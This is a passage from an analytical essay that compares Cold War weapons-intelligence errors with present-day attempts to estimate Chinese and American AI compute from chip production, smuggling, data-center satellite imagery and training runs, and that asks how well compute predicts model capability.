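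RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap scare influenced the very close presidential election of 1960 and set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War.

### The tubes and the Iraq war

In Iraq, a false alarm contributed to the case for war. The tubes were the main evidence for the nuclear judgment in the October 2002 estimate, and Congress authorized the use of force within two weeks. Nearly 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqis died in the war that followed.

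The tubes did not cause the invasion by themselves. The administration also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons and ties to terrorists, and those accusations did not depend on the tubes. A correct judgment about the tubes might have changed the votes of some members of Congress or the positions of some allies without stopping the war. But a nuclear weapon was the most frightening prospect in the government's case, and without the tubes there was little good evidence that Iraq was working on one.

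Even if the aluminum tubes contributed only slightly to the decision to invade Iraq, a small share of the war's cost is far more than the cost of an unnecessary precaution. Inspections were cheaper and already working, since the international inspectors had concluded before the invasion that the tubes were for rockets.

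## From chips and data centers to AI capability: the steps and their errors

Analysts now also use factories and purchases to judge how advanced a country is in artificial intelligence. Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and models trained with more computing power, or compute, have tended to be more capable. Researchers in the United States therefore count the chips that Chinese companies make, buy or smuggle, and measure the data centers that house them. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and officials who want to loosen or tighten the rules need to know how much compute China has despite them.

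A chip contributes to a new model only if someone makes it, sells or smuggles it to a developer, installs and powers it, keeps it in use, and uses it for training rather than for answering users' requests. It must then work alongside thousands of others in one training run, and the run has to produce a good model.

### How far a correct chip count can mislead

Suppose an analyst learns that a company has bought 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100 when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. The analyst assumes that the company uses them all in one training run for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. The analyst also assumes 40 percent utilization, meaning that the chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical top speed. The run then takes

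100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Now suppose that the company has installed only half the chips, that 30 percent of those serve the run, and that utilization is 30 percent:

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

The result is about one-ninth as large, although the analyst counted the chips correctly. As with the truck factory, every assumption was too high, and the errors multiplied.

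An AI estimate can also easily be too low. Suppose the same company also rents 50,000 similar chips abroad, which its purchase records would not show, and runs them at 40 percent utilization for the same 90 days. The rented chips add 1.6 × 10^26 operations, bringing the total to 1.9 × 10^26, more than half the analyst's original figure.

### Chips made

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire collected the estimates of Huawei's 2025 output available late that year and added a high case that he meant to be implausibly generous. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimated that Huawei's 2025 output had equaled McGuire's high case.

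| Who made the estimate | AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 |

If Epoch AI is right, the US government's figure was a quarter of the true one. Foreign parts may explain much of the difference. According to McGuire, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Chinese firms had also stockpiled foreign memory. Analysts who looked only at what Chinese factories could make would have missed these dies and the memory.

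Counting dies alone would have led to the opposite error. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish no more than 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Allied analysts had made the same mistake when they counted fuel controls for V-1 flying bombs.

Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's 2026 output from its memory supply. It expects 750,000 chips with slower, more plentiful memory; 430,000 with HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier; 240,000 with Chinese HBM; and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. The total is 1.5 million, which is also the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. This match only partly confirms the estimate, because the figure of 750,000 also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

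Chip counts also mislead unless they are adjusted for speed. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many operations a second. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, but they amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Nvidia's total compute at roughly 25 times Huawei's. Huawei would still be far behind even if the estimate of its output were wrong by a factor of two.

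Nvidia's production is much easier to estimate than the Bison bomber's was, because Nvidia reports its AI hardware revenue every quarter and CIA analysts never had a sales report from the Bison's factory. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its price. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation and three million of the next, Blackwell, through October 2025.

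### Chips sold, licensed or smuggled

An export license shows that a sale is legal, but the chips may never arrive. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China in six months, according to records a House committee published in November 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gave the exact figure as 879,868 and reported that companies had asked for 3.4 million. It was unclear how many chips reached China. Similarly, by the spring of 2001 the factory had made only about 2,000 of the 60,000 aluminum tubes Iraq had ordered.

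Smuggled chips are harder to count, and researchers mostly extrapolate from cases that have come to light. The next table gives their estimates.

| Source | Period | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000–565,000 |
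| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

By Epoch AI's count, indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, so large-scale smuggling is well established. The total is uncertain by a factor of more than five. ChinaTalk raised its middle estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000, after news of a single case in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly schemed to supply Chinese buyers with $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

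*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives a higher figure, reporting that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China despite the restrictions. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. The figure is hard to check because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers.

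Part of their case rests on public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of that mismatch could be innocent, because Chinese customs officers record where a product was made, while Taiwanese officers record where it is going first. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The price is better evidence, because shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary servers. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is not far above 1 for the mismatch and much higher for the price.

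Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee chairman at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this before. The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had an interest in denying it, but it hardly helps in estimating how many chips are smuggled. Senators pressed Huang for numbers, and *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) calls his answers evasive.

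Huang may not know the number, because a manufacturer can count its own sales but may lose track of the chips after the first resale. Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

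### Chips in one country, users in another

Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A rented chip can stay in Malaysia while engineers in Beijing use it, so a count of the hardware in China would miss it.

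ChinaTalk tried to add up every source.

| Source of compute | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The largest item also has the widest range in absolute terms, because ChinaTalk had to guess at data centers nobody has discovered. The low end of the total matches the sum of the four low ends, and the high end matches the sum of the four high ends. That range would be right if all four estimates were likely to err in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

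A second ChinaTalk writer worked backward from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure. ChinaTalk is still confident in it only to within a factor of ten.

These numbers may soon be out of date. In November 2026 the US government banned Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy, and began requiring licenses for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The figure for rented chips should fall if the rules work, but if they mainly push the business into less visible channels, analysts will know less than before.

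Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision by June 2025. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so this equals about 800,000 H100s. A government speech cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article gave a total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, twice as much six months later. At 16-bit precision, that would be 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. But the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if the officials were counting 8-bit operations, the total would equal only 800,000 H100s. The apparent doubling could be real growth or a switch from counting 16-bit operations to counting 8-bit ones.

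### Installed and powered chips

Chips give off heat, and a data center has to get rid of it. Epoch AI uses this to estimate how many chips a building holds. Its researchers search satellite images for the cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, then estimate the heat that the units can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. This gives the power available to the computers:

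computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A second formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = computer power / power per chip, including its share of other equipment

An analyst can look up a chip's computing power in its specifications, but first has to know which chip the data center uses. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

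CIA analysts did something similar when they measured the roofs at Fili. Cooling is a better measure than floor space, because a given fan removes about as much heat in China as in Texas, while a Soviet factory may not have used its floor space as an American one did. For one Google building in Nebraska, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for the building.

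Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies file public permits. Small sites are easy to miss, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but does not detail how to analyze the images, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work.

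### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, apply the method to one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They leave out the buildings in the North zone, which have few cooling towers and so probably do not hold powerful AI chips. An analyst who measured only floor space would have treated all three zones alike.

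Four complete buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. To find out whether they were running, the researchers checked satellite images for water vapor above the cooling towers and colored ghost images around the fans. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan appears in a different position in each color. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026.

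They inferred from Huawei's sales, and an assumed four-month lag between sale and installation, that these three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even for a well-photographed site, the high end of the range is almost four times the low end. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute.

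The researchers check this estimate by noting that Horinger would account for a plausible 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold. This check is only partly independent, because they had used the same sales figures to decide which chips were in the buildings.

### Announced sites and finished ones

A building can look finished long before anyone uses it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records that one building on the campus was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers, but was not operational until May 2026. Another building, under construction in August 2026, should open in early 2028. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually grow to 50 buildings.

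Announcements are even less reliable. The state-run *Global Times* reported in August 2026 that a campus in the nearby city of Ulanqab was complete and in operation (*Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*). The 2-gigawatt capacity it gave was the planned total, and a campus can open with only a small part of its computers installed. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) put the whole region's computing capacity that month at 363,000 petaflops. That would equal about 370,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit precision, or half as many if it is for 8-bit.

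One way to test an announced data center is to compare the chips it needs with the supply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026. DeepSeek would need at least about half of them, so its plan is possible but unlikely to be completed soon.

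American plans slip as well. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin data center in January 2025. Besides overestimating capacity by counting it too early, analysts can underestimate it by using old figures. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a year-old figure for the largest site would be less than a third of the current one.

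### Chips kept busy

In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that many of China's new AI data centers were unused. It cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were idle. If that had been true nationwide, an estimate based on installed capacity would have been five times too high. But the figure covered only new facilities, and many of China's best chips were in older ones or abroad.

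More recent evidence suggests that less capacity is idle. Epoch AI has already reduced its estimate for Huawei's buildings to reflect a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent in the district around Horinger. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. But occupancy only shows that the racks hold equipment, and the chips in them may still be idle.

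Chinese developers also complain of a shortage of computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in December 2025. A shortage makes it safer to assume that good chips are in use, as it did with Germany's tank-wheel factories. Buildings can still sit idle during a shortage, because a developer may have no use for slow or badly connected chips in a remote province.

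Busy chips may still run far below their rated speed. On paper, a 910C does 76 percent as many operations as an H100, but DeepSeek researchers found that it performs only 60 percent as well. ChinaTalk's total also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and Nvidia would not service smuggled ones.

### Chips assigned to training

The same chip can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the building looks the same from above either way. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because companies often keep their rental contracts secret.

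The type of chip can suggest whether it will be used to train models or to run them. Epoch AI expects half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be the 950PR, which is designed to process users' prompts. Chinese customers also bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is good at running models and poor at training them. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100-equivalents, which is reasonable for training but understates how many users they could serve.

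Analysts who have tried to separate the two uses give wide ranges. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 percent.

### One training run

A country's total chip count can overstate what any one developer can do. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, and China's are spread among competing companies. For example, the licenses published in November allowed Tencent 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, and neither company has an obvious reason to lend its chips to the other.

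Chips that work individually may also fail when used together to train a model. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. An analyst who had counted DeepSeek's Ascend chips correctly would have wrongly predicted that DeepSeek could train R2 on them.

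The problem may be temporary. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it used 50,000 Chinese chips to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can now do more than Huawei's failure with R2 suggests.

The distance between Chinese developers and the chips they rent abroad probably makes little difference to large training runs, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data center. A reader made this point in response to ChinaTalk, which argues that the delay in sending data over long distances probably rules out such runs.

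### Better and worse views than of Soviet factories

Today's analysts can see the early steps of this chain much better than the CIA could see the Soviet ones. They know which company makes most of the world's AI chips and roughly how many it sells, while the CIA never located the factory that was supposedly producing intercontinental missiles. Cottier and Bye had satellite images of Horinger less than three months old, whereas the CIA's study of Fili relied on German film from 1942.

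The later steps are harder to observe. A Bison bomber was large, had one purpose and sat on an airfield where it could be photographed, so analysts could count the deployed bombers as well as study the factory. AI chips are small enough to smuggle, and once they are inside a building, an outsider can't tell who is using them or how heavily. A company can also switch them from serving customers to training a model without any change visible from above.

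The final step, from a training run to a capable model, depends on the developer's data and methods as well as the number of operations. The evidence about chips, cooling and trade provides no information about the data or methods.

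## How estimates of AI capability from computing power have fared

Developers release many of their models, so anyone can compare a developer's models with what people expected from its chips. When the models are better or worse than expected, people were wrong about how many chips the developer had or used, or about how good a model a given amount of compute would produce.

### Meta and Llama 4

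In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of the year, or the equivalent of almost 600,000 counting its other chips. That October he told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s, a bigger cluster than any he had seen reported. An estimate based on chips would have placed Llama 4 among the best models in the world.

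Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. On LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, a version of Maverick tuned for conversation came second, while the version Meta had released came 32nd. Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May that the company had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

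Zuckerberg's chip count was a poor guide to how much compute went into the models, though nobody has shown that the count was wrong. Meta reported that training Scout and Maverick took 7.38 million H100-hours in total. A fleet of 350,000 chips provides 8.4 million chip-hours a day, so the final runs for both models used less than one day of Meta's capacity. Experiments, failed runs and Behemoth, which Meta used to help train Maverick, would add a great deal. But Meta said it trained Behemoth on about 32,000 chips, less than a tenth of the 350,000. Meta also needed chips to rank posts and advertisements.

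Behemoth itself looks more like an error in the conversion. A common rule for estimating the compute in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Behemoth was trained on at least 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) and has 288 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. The rule therefore gives about 5 × 10^25 operations. That was more than Meta had used for any earlier Llama model, but Behemoth still wasn't good enough to release on schedule.

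### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

DeepSeek surprised people in the other direction, by achieving more than they expected with its computing power. In a paper from December 2024, it said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, in 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek added that this left out earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

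Outsiders gave much higher counts. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated around 50,000 chips but thought they were a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s.

These figures could both be right, though they are often treated as conflicting answers to the same question. DeepSeek was describing a training run, while the outsiders were estimating all the computing power the company could use. A fleet of 50,000 H800s could have supplied 2.79 million chip-hours in a little over two days.

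The stated figure also passes a rough check. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The chips would have had to run at about a third of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, a typical rate, to finish in the time DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek could have misreported the tokens as well as the hours, but anyone can download the model and confirm its size.

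Expectations failed at the step from computing power to capability. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that series, five months before DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Meta model on most tests and took about an eleventh of the chip-hours to train.

| Model | Release | Chip-hours reported by developer | Approximate training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.8 million | 3.8 × 10^25 |
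| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.4 million | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Postponed | None | At least 5 × 10^25 |

Maverick and V3 took similar amounts of compute to train, although Meta had many times as many chips as DeepSeek. Meta described Maverick's results in reasoning and coding as comparable to those of an updated V3. An analyst who knew only the compute used in each final training run would therefore have ranked these two models about right, while one who knew only how many chips each company had would have expected Meta to be far ahead. But the compute used in the final run would have misled an analyst comparing V3 with the older Llama.

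Better data and model designs explain much of that difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and V3's training used about 300,000 times as many, so the exact figures may not hold for leading models. Still, an analyst who converts computing power into capability at a rate even a year old is likely to underestimate an efficient newcomer.

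Governments seem to have missed DeepSeek's progress. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither Washington nor Beijing had any significant idea of its innovations before January 2025. Information about V3 had been public for only a few weeks by then.

### Chinese models in 2026

Chinese developers have kept doing better than their country's share of the world's chips would suggest. Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for decades, estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even though Washington tightened its chip controls during that time. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Usage is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because Chinese models cost about a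 tenth as much as American ones.

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), AI hardware researcher Lennart Heim put the US share of the compute he compared at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent. He still expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. He likened compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many different products or sell them everywhere.

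An example with invented shares shows how this could work. Suppose the leading American developer has a fifth of its country's 77 units of compute and uses a tenth of that for its best model, or about 1.5 units. If the leading Chinese developer has a quarter of its country's 12 units and uses half of that for its best model, it also uses 1.5 units.

Some Chinese models took little enough compute to train to make this plausible. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has released models with downloadable weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. Its Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens over two rounds. This took about 6 × 10^24 operations, excluding the later stages of training. Ten thousand H100s running at a third of their top speed could do that in three weeks. Even if ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available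 to Chinese companies, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, were ten times too high or too low, someone in China could still train such a model.

Some Chinese developers may also save compute through distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. Graylin rejects the claim that most Chinese advances came from copying American models this way, but says that most or all AI companies, including American ones, use distillation. A developer that distills another company's model benefits from chips that a count of its own hardware would miss.

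Chinese researchers are less impressed by their own position. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American developers had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said serving customers already used most of the Chinese companies' compute, leaving little for research. If he was right, few of them could put half their chips into one model, which the invented example assumes.

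Heim's forecast for 2025 was somewhat too optimistic about China, since the best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. But it was much closer than a forecast based on the ratio of 77 to 12 would have been. That ratio may be more useful for estimating how many people and companies each country can supply with AI, which Heim considered the more important contest.

### Whether inputs still predict results

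In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an unusual record of its own progress that reports the pretraining loss of its models. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss is more informative about a model than a chip count is, but developers measure it before they finish training the model.

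Research on earlier models had found a regular relation between compute and loss, known as a scaling law:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The constants a and b come from experiments. If b is 0.05 and the removable part of the loss is 0.50, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.054, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.048. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall a little more slowly each year.

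By contrast, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI can't have made the loss fall seven times as fast just by buying chips at its usual pace. Starting from the same point on the curve, its computing power would have to double seven times as often. That means growing 128-fold in a year if it had been doubling every year, or elevenfold if it had been doubling every two years.

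The slower starting rate fits an explanation by the forum commenter gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research and began using compute it already had. If so, the jump was mostly catching up. gw presents this as the default explanation that others must improve on, not as established fact. It fits the timing better than a sudden change in the number of chips.

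Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An outsider who assumed that OpenAI was using its growing stock of chips for ever-larger pretraining runs would have expected the loss to fall much further than it did. The models still improved greatly, because OpenAI put more of its compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

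The acceleration in early 2026 may also be partly an illusion. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of unseen text was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Two broad indexes of capability did not show the same acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a note by METR researchers, who hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

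*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a similar curve for Anthropic, which makes Claude and where Kaplan is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not cover reinforcement learning. If developers who know their own loss exactly still need other measures, an outsider with only a chip count needs them more.

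Changes in training methods can also alter the pace of progress at different times in different companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability. According to a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The commenter suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, an analyst would have needed to know each company's methods to predict when its progress would speed up.

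Google provides the best recent evidence that inputs still matter. It owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, yet it went more than seven months without a new flagship model before introducing Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on a broad index of tests, level with OpenAI's best model on that index. Google's previous flagship had scored 30. Google would have seemed to be underperforming for its stock of chips in August, but not in September.

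The new model also scored above the trend on Google's internal index. The news site Decrypt reported in October that Google credited this to more compute and organizational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research from AI itself, which supports the idea that Google gained capability mainly by investing more. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Google may have changed its view as its tools improved, or the two statements may cover different periods. Only Google knows how much of the gain came from compute.

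### Is the Cold War a good comparison?

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned of repeating the "bomber-missile gap" error with AI. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl make a similar argument in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They describe the missile gap and the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb as mistaken races. Hitler decided against an all-out bomb program in June 1942, but the American scientists did not know that, and Belfield and Ruhl think they were right to proceed given what they knew. They call for better intelligence and calmer judgment, and warn against complacency.

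They also cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and provoke others into spending heavily to match it. The Llama 4 episode was a small commercial example. Like the Soviet air force at its Moscow air displays, Meta showed a specially prepared version that made a better impression than the ordinary one.

People can also trust chip counts too much when the numbers are comforting. Belfield and Ruhl's reassurance about China rests largely on the kind of evidence that misled the Cold War analysts. They dismissed the more alarming talk of an "AI gap" because the United States and its allies led in the chip supply chain, research and talent. The lead in chips was real and has lasted, but Chinese models still came within months of the best American ones.

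Estimates of AI capability should be more reliable than the earlier weapons estimates. Compute is a direct cause of capability, and a company that has paid billions of dollars for chips has a strong reason to use them, whereas a Soviet aircraft plant could make other things until someone ordered bombers. A few firms also make most of the world's AI chips, so analysts start from a much better count. But OpenAI's two slow years in pretraining show that the step from chips to capability can still fail.

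The most important difference is that people can test a released model, so a mistaken estimate of a company's best public model rarely lasts long after its release. Belief in the missile gap lasted for almost four years because nobody could inspect the Soviet force. Most people who follow AI took about a month to realize how good DeepSeek's models were, since anyone could use them.

Tests do not cover models that developers have not released. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said at the January conference that the gap with the United States might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. OpenAI's published record includes an internal model with a lower loss than any it had released. Chinese companies have tended to release their strongest models openly, so American analysts can test much of what matters in China, while Chinese analysts have to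 infer more about the United States. That could change. Graylin reports that Alibaba is debating whether to keep releasing its models openly or protect its revenue.

Even a tested model has no single level of capability, because it can often do better by using more compute on each question. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task to reach the score that OpenAI's model reached with 27,000. Companies can also move chips between research, training and customers, so the compute behind today's public models does not show how much a developer could put into the next one.

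### Errors in both directions

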